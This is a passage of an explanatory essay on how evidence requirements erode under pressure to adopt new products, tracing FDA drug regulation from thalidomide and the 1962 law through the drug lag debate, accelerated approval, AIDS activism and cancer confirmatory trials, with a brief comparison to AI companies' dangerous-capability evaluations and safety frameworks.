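# How evidence requirements erode under pressure to adopt new technologies, from medicines to frontier AI

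## What does it mean for an evidence requirement to erode?

An evidence requirement is a rule or settled practice about what someone must show before a product may be sold, released or used. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and that it works before selling it. Makers of aircraft, vaccines and medical devices face their own requirements. Since 2023, some artificial intelligence (AI) companies have adopted voluntary requirements to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities.

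Meeting an evidence requirement takes time and money, and people go without the product during testing. Adoption pressure is anything that pushes for earlier or wider use, such as patients who want a treatment, the sponsor (the company that develops a drug and applies to sell it), rival firms, investors, politicians or a pandemic. A requirement erodes when the evidence required in practice falls and either nobody openly decided to lower it or the change isn't justified by new knowledge or a weighing of costs.

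Many reductions in evidence requirements are not erosion. The FDA lets companies test blood-pressure drugs by measuring blood pressure instead of counting strokes, which takes fewer patients and less time. According to FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, it does so because many trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure reduces strokes. That knowledge made the longer trials unnecessary. A requirement erodes when it falls without anyone deciding to lower it. This is erosion even if it turns out to do no harm, because nobody has checked whether it does.

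### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The FDA is the model people mention most often when they propose stricter rules for AI, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the policy research group AI Now Institute. The agency's demands on drug makers grew out of two disasters.

Under the law of 1906, a company could sell a drug without showing that it was safe. In 1937 one manufacturer's chemist made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. Nobody tested the mixture on animals or people before it went on sale, and it killed 107 people, many of them children (Bren, 2001). The FDA could act against the product only because the company had called it an elixir, which implies alcohol, and it contained none. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence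 of safety before selling a new drug. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes approval as still the default under that law, since a company that had heard nothing after 60 days could start selling.

Thalidomide was a German sedative that many women took for morning sickness. By 1960 it was on sale across Europe, South America and Canada, and in September of that year the Richardson-Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier, because her superiors thought it would be an easy first case. Kelsey found the long-term toxicity studies too short and the absorption data inadequate, and she thought the clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. She could delay approval only by telling the company that its application was incomplete, which forced it to resubmit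 with more data and restarted the 60-day review period. She did this repeatedly. The company's representative telephoned, visited and complained to her superiors, and the company told her that it wanted the drug on the market before Christmas, the best season for sleeping pills.

In December 1960 a British doctor reported painful nerve symptoms in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time, and Kelsey began to wonder what the drug might do to a fetus. By November 1961 the German pediatrician Widukind Lenz had traced a wave of severe birth defects to thalidomide. Bren gives an estimate of more than 10,000 affected children in 46 countries. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

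The rule that Kelsey enforced covered little besides sale. While she was holding up approval, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors "on an investigational basis", and the doctors gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, many of whom did not know the drug was experimental. The official count of American children harmed is 17. Jennifer Vanderbes, who tracked down survivors for a 2023 book, put the number at a couple of hundred in an interview for Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide’s Secret History and Harms in the U.S*. Her estimate probably can't be improved much, because doctors passed the pills to colleagues and kept poor records.

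Senator Estes Kefauver had meanwhile been holding hearings on the drug industry, at first about prices. Companies defended their prices by pointing to the cost of research, which drew attention to the research itself. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later recalled that it often amounted to a company doctor giving samples to a local physician, who wrote back, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Kefauver's bill had stalled, but after newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, both houses unanimously passed a rewritten version. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists its provisions, which ended approval by default, made companies prove effectiveness as well as safety, and required the FDA to re-examine the drugs it had let through since 1938 on safety alone.

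The thalidomide scandal won the votes for requiring proof of effectiveness, although it was not itself an argument for that requirement, since Kelsey had stopped the drug on safety grounds under the old law.

The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, a weaker standard than it sounds, since American lawyers place it somewhere between a scintilla and a preponderance of the evidence. The law got its force from a last-minute compromise requiring that the evidence come from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations by qualified experts. Congress defined neither adjective, and Junod notes that the industry did not see how much it had conceded. Over the following years, the FDA ruled out uncontrolled studies as proof and told companies defending their older drugs to produce at least two positive clinical studies. The review that followed removed more than 1,000 ineffective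 drugs and combinations from the market. Because the FDA raised the standard by interpreting those two adjectives, it could also lower the standard by reinterpreting them, without Congress changing the law.

### What a trial can show

Patients who take a drug often get better, or seem to, for reasons other than the drug. The disease may run its course, the patient may expect to improve, or a hopeful doctor may see improvement that is not there. Under FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, the regulation that now spells out the wording of the 1962 law, the purpose of a clinical investigation is to separate a drug's effect from these influences.

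A controlled trial compares patients who get the drug with a group who do not. In a randomized trial, chance decides who goes into which group. Without randomization, doctors tend to pick their healthier patients for the new treatment, which makes the drug look better than it is. The British statistician A. Bradford Hill used random assignment to test streptomycin against tuberculosis in a study published in 1948. Post-war Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, which made it easier to justify leaving some patients without it. Many trials are also double-blind, so neither the patient nor the researcher knows who is getting the drug. These methods spread slowly, and one expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. The main controlled study that a regulator relies on for approval is called the pivotal trial.

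The most reliable thing for a trial to measure is a clinical outcome, meaning whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of such an outcome, as blood pressure is for strokes. The FDA distinguishes validated surrogates, which are backed by clinical trials, from those that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The weaker kind can support accelerated approval, in which the FDA allows a drug to be sold on condition that later trials confirm that it helps.

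A drug can improve a surrogate and still increase deaths. After a heart attack some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, which the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress. The CAST trial tested whether suppressing them would also prevent deaths. The investigators gave one of the drugs to 755 patients and a placebo to 743, and stopped early, after an average of ten months. Total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, according to the figures in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. A study that counted only heartbeats would have made the drugs look successful. Even a validated surrogate can mislead in a new setting, as FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* warns, usually because the drug has other effects that the surrogate does not measure.

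### The counterparts in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind that runs chat assistants and programming tools. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Some of these evaluations are sets of exam questions. Others resemble clinical trials, such as uplift trials, in which testers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Anthropic used both on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, and also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. The exam questions are in effect a surrogate endpoint. A high score stands in for the outcome people fear, a novice with a working weapon, because no one could ethically run a trial that measured it directly. A model will also look safer than it is if testers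 do little to draw out what it can do.

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. A system card is the report a company publishes with a particular model, describing the tests it ran and what it found. The framework is like drug regulations and the system card is like a drug application, except that the company also reviews the application itself.

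The parallel between medicines and AI has one large gap. Drug makers have had to show a benefit since 1962. The AI Now Institute points out that AI policy has concentrated on harm and seldom requires evidence that a system does what its maker promises, and that without this evidence nobody can tell whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Five parts that can weaken

An evidence requirement sets how much and what kind of evidence a company needs, whether it is due before or after launch, who produces and checks it, and what happens if it is missing. Each of these can weaken while the others stay the same.

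Erosion is easiest to see in the number of studies required. The FDA long expected two rigorous studies for a new drug, reasoning that a second trial guards against a fluke or a hidden bias in the first. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one would normally be enough, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026).

A change in the kind of evidence is easier to miss than a drop in the amount. If an AI company ran ten evaluations on one model and ten on its successor, but replaced the uplift trials with exam questions, the two system cards would look equally thorough.

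Accelerated approval moves the decisive trial to after a drug's launch. The AI Now Institute argues that a regulator has the most leverage before launch, because the company cannot sell anything until it complies, and that the FDA's ability to act drops considerably once a drug is in use. If so, a requirement to run a trial after launch is weaker than a requirement to complete the same trial before launch.

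Who checks the evidence can change without any change in the law. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association evaluated drugs, and only products with the council's seal could be advertised in the association's journal. The association dropped the program in the 1950s, and advertising in its publications rose sharply. The FDA still reviewed drugs for safety, but an outside check on claims of benefit was gone. Developers of frontier AI models usually run and interpret the tests themselves, sometimes with outsiders they invite.

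The strength of a requirement also depends on what happens when evidence is missing. Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale if the FDA did nothing, whereas afterwards it stayed off the market. A requirement can also erode when its wording stays the same but its penalties go unenforced. US law requires sponsors to post the results of many trials within a year of completion, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2021 the FDA had sent four notices of noncompliance and collected none of an estimated $19 billion in fines. Under enforcement discretion, by contrast, a regulator announces that it will not apply a rule that legally covers a product, which at least gives the public a decision to object to. The FDA has done this with many low-risk health apps.

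### How a standard falls

Sometimes a regulator lowers a standard openly, and everyone can see what changed and who changed it. The FDA did this in February 2026, when Marty Makary, who led the agency, and Vinay Prasad, one of his deputies, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the default would now be one adequate and well-controlled study plus "confirmatory evidence". They argued that modern methods let the agency and the sponsor put their effort into one good trial. If that is true, the standard fell without eroding, but there is room for doubt. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials criticized how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that Makary and Prasad cited no evidence for the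 surge in drug development they predicted.

A standard can also remain formally in place while exceptions to it become routine. Since the 1980s, Congress and the FDA have created special designations and faster routes to approval, each for a limited class of drugs. Over half of the new products approved between 1980 and 2022 used at least one, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. That figure overstates the fall in evidence, because some designations only speed up the review or reward work on rare diseases. Accelerated approval, however, changes what a company must show before approval, and it accounted for more than one in ten new approvals after 1992.

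Erosion is hardest to detect when the rules stay the same but officials apply them more loosely. The term "substantial evidence" leaves room for this. Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025) observe in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* that most jurisdictions never define the term explicitly, and that regulators increasingly accept earlier or less mature evidence under it. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after its outside advisers had voted against it. A senior official, who had raised the concern that a rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances, overruled her own review team.

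What looks like erosion of an evidence requirement may be officials using the judgment the law leaves them. In *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) point out that without explicit criteria for a decision, it is difficult to tell undue influence from legitimate discretion. They searched for empirical studies of what sways the FDA apart from trial data and found only fifteen. Ten of these mainly measured how fast the agency approved drugs, which is little help in judging whether it should have approved them.

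The same standard can erode in more than one of these ways. According to BioPharma Dive's report on the 2026 announcement, Congress changed the law in 1997 to let a single pivotal trial suffice in some cases, and many drugs then reached the market on one. This exception had already weakened the two-trial default considerably before the FDA openly dropped it.

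## When is it right to ask for less evidence?

A regulator can err by approving a new drug that does not work, or by rejecting or delaying one that does. Patients who take a useless drug risk side effects for no benefit and may miss out on a better treatment, and they or their insurers pay for the drug. Rejecting or delaying a good drug harms the patients who would have taken it, most of whom never learn that it could have helped them.

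In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay on American drug policy, Seidman argues that Congress cares more about victims it can see. A child harmed by a drug can appear at a hearing, and investigators can trace the harm to a particular approval. The people who died waiting for a drug are much harder to identify. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that the agency could not find one congressional hearing about its failure to approve a drug.

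### One trial or two

Suppose companies bring 1,000 drug candidates to their pivotal trials. A trial passes 90% of the drugs that work (statisticians call this 90% power) and, by luck, 2.5% of the useless ones. If 300 of the 1,000 work, one trial lets through an average of 270 good drugs and 17.5 useless ones. If the regulator requires a second trial, those averages fall to 243 and 0.4. The table also shows the results if only 100 work.

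| Candidates that work | Trials required | Good drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | One | 270 | 17.5 | 6% |
| 30% | Two | 243 | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| 10% | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 10% | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

When 30% of candidate drugs work, requiring a second trial keeps out 17 useless drugs and loses 27 good ones. The second trial is then worth requiring only if approving a useless drug does at least 1.6 times as much harm as losing a good one. When 10% work, it keeps out 22 useless drugs and loses 9 good ones, so it is worth requiring even if approving a useless drug does only half as much harm as losing a good one. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a more extreme case, in which there are twenty useless drugs for every good one and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. At least half of all approved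 drugs are then useless.

The table leaves out the time a second trial takes, which makes the two-trial rule look better than it is. It also counts a good drug that fails a trial as lost forever, when the company might try again, and this makes the rule look worse.

Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept these statistics. They argue that one trial is enough because laboratory work on how a drug acts now screens out most inert substances before the pivotal trial. This implies that a large share of the candidates that reach that trial work, but they don't estimate the share.

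### The drug lag

The 1962 law made drug testing much longer and more expensive. The company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to market an epinephrine preparation in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968. In the 1970s critics argued that the law had created a "drug lag", in which Americans got useful medicines late or never.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the damage. He reasoned that if false claims had been tricking doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped once doctors found out. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that doctors had wasted little money. He estimated that the 1962 law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 to $400 million through fewer new drugs and less information,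 and another $50 million through weaker competition. He put the net loss at $250 to $350 million a year.

Much of this depends on whether doctors can tell which drugs work. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who questioned Peltzman at a hearing in 1973, pointed to a drug that doctors often prescribed even though most experts thought they should rarely use it. A doctor can go on prescribing a useless drug for years, because many patients recover anyway. Steady demand is therefore weak evidence that pre-1962 drugs worked.

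The FDA also objected that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which Peltzman had allowed for, and that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's judgments of importance were subjective. The economists Grabowski and Vernon agreed with part of his case, concluding in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation had been a major cause of the rising cost and risk of developing drugs.

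The pharmacologist William Wardell made an argument that the FDA found harder to dismiss, because he named drugs. He compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found the United States well behind. Two of the drugs missing from the American market, practolol and oxprenolol, treated heart conditions with fewer cardiac and bronchial side effects than the alternative sold there. FDA staff told Seidman that the agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and they blamed one official who could block approvals and distrusted everything drug companies told him.

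In 1973 the FDA told the Senate that Americans lacked no significant drug "known to be safe and effective". This was almost true by definition, since the FDA decided which drugs counted as known to be safe and effective. A year later Richard Crout, who ran its Bureau of Drugs, took the statement back. He said any lag in important drugs was "an inevitable result of the standards set by our laws", and he opposed repealing those laws.

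Wardell showed that a lag existed, but it is less clear that it harmed Americans overall. More side effects of the two heart drugs were discovered after British doctors started using them. An economist on a government review panel concluded that the evidence did not support a firm judgment either way.

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) found unprecedented net benefits from the fast approval of COVID-19 vaccines, though a vaccine in a pandemic is an unusually favorable case. Mulligan also argues, more generally, that many people use unproven treatments the FDA does not control while they wait for an approved drug. Stricter rules can therefore push some patients toward products with no evidence.

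### A different threshold for each disease

Peltzman judged the 1962 law as a whole, but the harm from waiting depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the best limit on the chance that a useless drug passes, separately for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. The usual limit is 2.5%.

They rated the harm of both mistakes on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. Approving a useless drug does 0.07 of harm to each patient, the average burden of side effects from medical treatment. Failing to approve a good drug does as much harm as the disease itself, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted the harm of waiting, since every patient added to a trial delays a good drug for everyone. Adding 1,000 patients to each arm of the trial does 4% as much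 harm as never approving the drug. Then they looked for the trial size and approval threshold with the least expected harm.

The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates that the best significance threshold for pancreatic cancer is between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times looser than the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it is 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than usual. In the 2015 version, the best threshold is 16.6% for cirrhosis and 1.3% for diabetes, and the usual threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases.

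These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drug candidates work. If 60% work, the pancreatic cancer threshold rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, so the regulator would approve more than half of the useless drugs it saw. If only 10% work, the same formulas give a threshold of about 4%. So a deadly disease justifies a much looser threshold only when a good share of the candidates work. The calculation also counts only health effects, not the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs.

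A looser threshold also changes which drugs companies bring forward. A company can profit from testing a drug it knows to be useless if the drug's chance of passing by luck, multiplied by the value of an approval, exceeds the cost of the trial. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the threshold should stay below the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. The paper cites an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every drug that reaches a final-stage trial, so they have many bad drugs they could test.

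Bates and colleagues assume that the final trials cost $50 million. Under a two-trial rule, a company that tested a useless drug would lose $44 million on average if approval was worth $10 billion, and gain $13 million if it was worth $100 billion. They conclude that two trials are more than enough for typical drugs and too few for blockbusters. The same arithmetic is an argument against very loose thresholds. With a threshold of 27.8%, testing a useless pancreatic cancer drug would be profitable on average if approval was worth more than $180 million. With a single trial at 2.5%, approval would have to be worth more than $2 billion. In practice, insurers, lawsuits and reputational damage would deter some companies from testing useless drugs.

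A threshold can also be so strict that companies never test some good drugs, and these losses do not appear in any approval record. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) modeled companies that decide whether to run a trial and how large to make it. They found that a 5% threshold, which they take as the FDA's standard, is about right for a drug with median revenue. For a cancer drug earning around $5 billion, they found a threshold between 10% and 20% would save good drugs without attracting useless ones. They worry most about drugs for rare diseases, which earn little.

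Their thresholds are looser than those of Bates and colleagues largely because they count the cost of developing the drug, typically $650 million for a cancer drug, as well as the cost of the trial. But a company deciding whether to revive an abandoned drug has already spent that money, so only the cost of the trial can deter it. For abandoned drugs, the stricter thresholds are probably closer to correct.

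### The case for speed in rare diseases

In February 2026 a Senate committee held the kind of hearing that Schmidt had been unable to find, titled "From Regulator to Roadblock". In *Testimony of Annie Kennedy*, Kennedy (2026), speaking for the EveryLife Foundation, an advocacy group, said that about 95% of the more than 10,000 known rare diseases have no approved treatment. She argued that randomized, placebo-controlled trials are neither appropriate nor ethical when patients are few, diagnosis often comes late, and many patients decline quickly.

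Cara O'Neill, a doctor whose daughter has Sanfilippo syndrome, a fatal form of childhood dementia, told a U.S. Senate committee about three children with the disease (Cure Sanfilippo Foundation, *Foundation's O'Neill among expert witnesses to testify before U.S. Senate committee*, 2026). One girl got no treatment and died just before she turned 15. O'Neill's daughter received a gene therapy at six and a half, in a trial that began in 2016. At 16 she can run and feed herself with a fork, and she communicates with picture cards. A third girl, who got a higher dose at a younger age, is now 10 and reads books and plays softball. In 2025 the FDA declined to approve the therapy because of questions about manufacturing, and children outside the trial are losing brain function while they wait.

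Three children cannot show how well the therapy works, because the disease might have progressed differently in each of them anyway. O'Neill's better argument is about mechanism. A single faulty gene lets a toxic substance build up in the brain, and the level of that substance dropped in every treated child within six months. If this makes the therapy likely to work, its odds of success and the severity of the disease both favor asking for less evidence. The risk is that the substance is a misleading surrogate, as extra heartbeats were in the CAST trial.

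Kennedy also counted at least 23 letters since the start of 2025 in which the FDA declined to approve rare-disease treatments. Without the number of applications, this count does not show that the agency has become stricter. BioSpace's *Rare Disease Patients Can't Wait for Regulatory Process*, an opinion column by a consultant to drug companies, says that nobody at the hearing asked the FDA to lower its standards. But it asks the FDA to accept surrogate endpoints and very small trials, which usually provide less evidence than a large trial of clinical outcomes. The column would be more convincing if it argued that less evidence is the right amount for these diseases.

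### Four tests for telling justified loosening from erosion

A lower evidence requirement is less likely to be erosion if someone decided openly to ask for less and new knowledge supported the change. Any such decision can still be wrong, so it also matters whether the regulator got the missing evidence later and whether it could undo the decision.

**Was it decided openly?** In the early 1970s the FDA's leaders sped up approvals partly by sidelining medical officers who took an adversarial stance toward drug companies. A 1977 government report found that the leaders had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods and then covered them up, but that the industry had not directed them and they sincerely believed approval should be easier. Their conduct was not open, yet it may have helped patients who needed heart drugs whose approval had been blocked. A regulator can also make a bad decision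 openly.

Openness is also hard to judge when officials decide case by case. In an earlier paper, *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates and colleagues quote a 2021 study suggesting that the FDA has no consistent standard for "substantial evidence" when it applies flexible criteria. If so, there may be no clear baseline for judging whether evidence requirements have fallen.

One test is whether new knowledge supported asking for less evidence. This test is too strict in one way, because a regulator can have good reason to ask for less without learning anything new. It may decide that it had been undervaluing the time of dying patients. The test is also easy to pass with a well-chosen example. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts, and whose effect later showed up in national death rates. We can't tell from one success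 picked afterwards how many drugs with similar early results failed.

**Was the missing evidence collected later?** In the 1970s Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits proposed a "conditional release" stage, in which only approved doctors could prescribe a new drug while researchers gathered evidence that it worked. The answer to this question comes years after the decision to accept less evidence. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and in a very rare disease there may be no untreated patients left for comparison.

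**Can the decision be undone?** A regulator can take a drug off the market, but it cannot reverse the harm the drug has done, and patients who believe in the drug will fight to keep it. This test also tends to favor caution because an agency that rejects a drug today can approve it next year, even though a child with Sanfilippo syndrome may suffer irreversible harm during the delay.

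## What happened when drugs could be approved before they were shown to help patients?

Congress never enacted the conditional release that Senators Kennedy and Javits had proposed, but the FDA adopted something close to it during the AIDS epidemic. By October 1988 AIDS had killed about 45,000 Americans, and patients lived an average of three years after diagnosis. The only approved treatment, AZT, had severe side effects and delayed death without preventing it. On October 11 more than 1,000 people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Some lay on the steps with cardboard tombstones, one bearing the words "I got the placebo". Police arrested nearly 175 people.

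The organizer was ACT UP, an activist group founded in New York the year before. According to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), the group wanted the FDA to approve drugs sooner, once companies had shown them to be safe and theoretically effective. It also wanted trials in people with AIDS to compare new drugs with existing ones instead of placebos. It did not ask the FDA to stop requiring proof of effectiveness. Jim Eigo, a member, told a federal committee in 1989 that the group disagreed with "radical deregulators of the right who would abolish all efficacy requirements".

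Within a week of the protest, the FDA issued a rule meant to speed approval of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. A later program, Parallel Track, let doctors prescribe experimental AIDS drugs to patients outside the trials.

### The 1992 rules

The FDA began approving AIDS drugs on surrogate endpoints before it had formal rules for doing so. In 1991 it approved the drug ddI based on eight weeks of data about CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Patients who switched from AZT to ddI gained about 15 CD4 cells per cubic millimeter of blood, while the counts of patients who stayed on AZT kept falling. A year later the same trial confirmed that switching helped patients, though only modestly.

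In December 1992 the FDA turned this practice into rules for accelerated approval. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. The sponsor must show in controlled trials that the drug changes a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The FDA can then approve the drug, and the sponsor sells it while running a confirmatory trial to show whether patients are better off. If they are, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the sponsor does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval, but the law does not require it to.

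The FDA set no numerical threshold for "reasonably likely". When it published the rules in the Federal Register (1992), it wrote that whether an endpoint qualifies is "inevitably a matter of judgment". It denied that it was lowering its standard, arguing that a different type of data could meet the same legal test. One commenter warned that the rules would put ineffective drugs on the market. The FDA replied that it did not expect large numbers of such drugs, but acknowledged that surrogate endpoints had failed before, as in the CAST trial.

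### Activists who asked for better trials

Some of the people who had demanded speed were already having doubts. In April 1992 an FDA advisory committee considered ddC, an AIDS drug made by Roche. Mark Harrington, a member of ACT UP's treatment committee, sat on the panel as the patients' representative. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (2001), he recalls voting to approve it for use with AZT "even though I saw no evidence that it was safe and effective", because patients had so few options and most activists wanted it. In the only solid clinical trial, twice as many patients had died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT.

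Roche promised follow-up studies and, by Harrington's account, never did them. In 1993 a publicly funded trial found that ddC plus AZT was no better than AZT alone in patients who had already taken AZT.

Harrington (1996), in *Access versus Answers*, blames the incentives. Once a drug was on sale, its maker had much less reason to finish the promised studies, and the FDA would find it nearly impossible to remove a drug that merely did not work. Harrington also recounts that at the May 1994 hearing on another AIDS drug, d4T, the committee's chair, baffled by the data, asked an FDA official whether evidence was required. The official said it was not, but confirmed that it was allowed.

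By then Harrington belonged to the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP. That June the group and three other AIDS organizations wrote to the head of the FDA about saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs called protease inhibitors. Roche was preparing to apply for accelerated approval with data on fewer than 300 patients, all of whom had taken the drug for less than six months. The organizations asked the FDA to hold off, warning that an approval would set too low a standard for the whole class. Other activists were furious. "We were naive," Spencer Cox of the Treatment Action Group told *Time* for its article *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*. "There are standards for a reason." The Treatment Action Group proposed a trial of 18,000 people who would all receive standard care, with half also taking a protease inhibitor and half a placebo.

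No one ran a trial that large, but companies did change their plans. Roche doubled one of its main trials from 1,500 patients to 3,000. Abbott tested its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir, with a design from the activists. Patients could take whichever older drugs they liked, and were randomly assigned to add either ritonavir or a placebo. In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS, and the FDA gave it full approval almost at once. A trial that counts deaths can be short when the drug works well and the patients are very sick.

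The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995. Harrington argues that approving it in mid-1994 would have harmed thousands of patients, because the drug was too weak to suppress HIV and would have left them with strains resistant to the better drugs that arrived in 1996. He is judging his own campaign, and he leaves out whatever patients lost by waiting. In May 1996 Roche reported that even saquinavir, combined with an older drug, had prolonged survival in patients with advanced disease.

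### What the follow-up trials found

Cancer drugs later accounted for most accelerated approvals, including 83% of those between 2012 and 2021. The usual surrogate for these drugs is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrink by at least a set amount. Because tumors rarely shrink on their own, the FDA often accepts response rates from trials with no comparison group. But a tumor that shrinks can become resistant to the drug and grow back, so the patient may not live any longer.

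In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 129 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA from 2013 to 2023. Of these approvals, 46 were more than five years old. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life in 43% of the 46, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Another 22% had been withdrawn, and the remaining 15% were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years.

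These percentages correspond to 20 uses with a demonstrated benefit and 29 conversions, so the FDA converted at least nine without evidence that patients lived longer or better. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes the evidence behind all 48 conversions of drugs approved in those eleven years. The FDA relied on longer survival for 40% of them and on progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate and measures the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, for 44%. Most of the rest relied on response rate, the same kind of evidence that had earned the original approval. The FDA converted one drug even though its confirmatory trial was negative.

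The 43% figure somewhat understates the pathway's success because seven of the 46 uses still had trials running. Among the rest, about half showed a benefit. Delaying a cancer's growth may also matter to patients even when they do not live longer. But a statistically clear gain in survival can amount to a few weeks.

Withdrawals used to be rarer. RAPS's *Accelerated approval in oncology* reported that, in a 2018 FDA review, companies had withdrawn 5 of 93 cancer uses. By August 2024, the count was 30 of 166. FDA's *Withdrawn*, the agency's list of cancer uses it no longer approves, has 31 entries. Of these, 25 date from 2020 or later, and none fall between October 2013 and February 2020. Around 2021, the agency began pressing companies about approvals whose confirmatory trials had failed. So the low figure in 2018 was probably due both to good drugs and to a lack of pressure from the FDA.

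Delays persist. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of the 67 American cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation in 2025 had passed their deadlines. In March 2026 the company Ipsen announced that it would withdraw tazemetostat, a drug for a lymphoma and a rare sarcoma, because a later trial had linked it to new blood cancers, according to OncLive's *The OncFive* (2026).

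In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues studied the 102 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022 and later converted to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial had begun by the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it had not. Drugs that turned out to extend survival converted in 2.2 years, against 3.7 for the others. Some of the gap between trials that started early and those that started late may arise because companies are keener to test their best drugs. Either way, a long wait for results is a sign that a drug may not extend survival.

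Doctors often adopt drugs before trials confirm that they help patients. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, and his colleagues found that across 29 cancer uses, prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by only one point after conversion to regular approval. According to Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval*, which describes the study, companies may therefore have little reason to finish their confirmatory trials quickly. A successful trial would add little to sales, while a failed one could lose the company its market.

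### Makena, Aduhelm and Elevidys

In January 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported on 24 accelerated approvals and found concerns about three: Makena, Aduhelm and the Duchenne drug eteplirsen. The FDA approved all three despite doubts among its reviewers or outside advisers, according to the report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. These figures can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the investigators chose ten of the 24 drugs for having already raised concerns.

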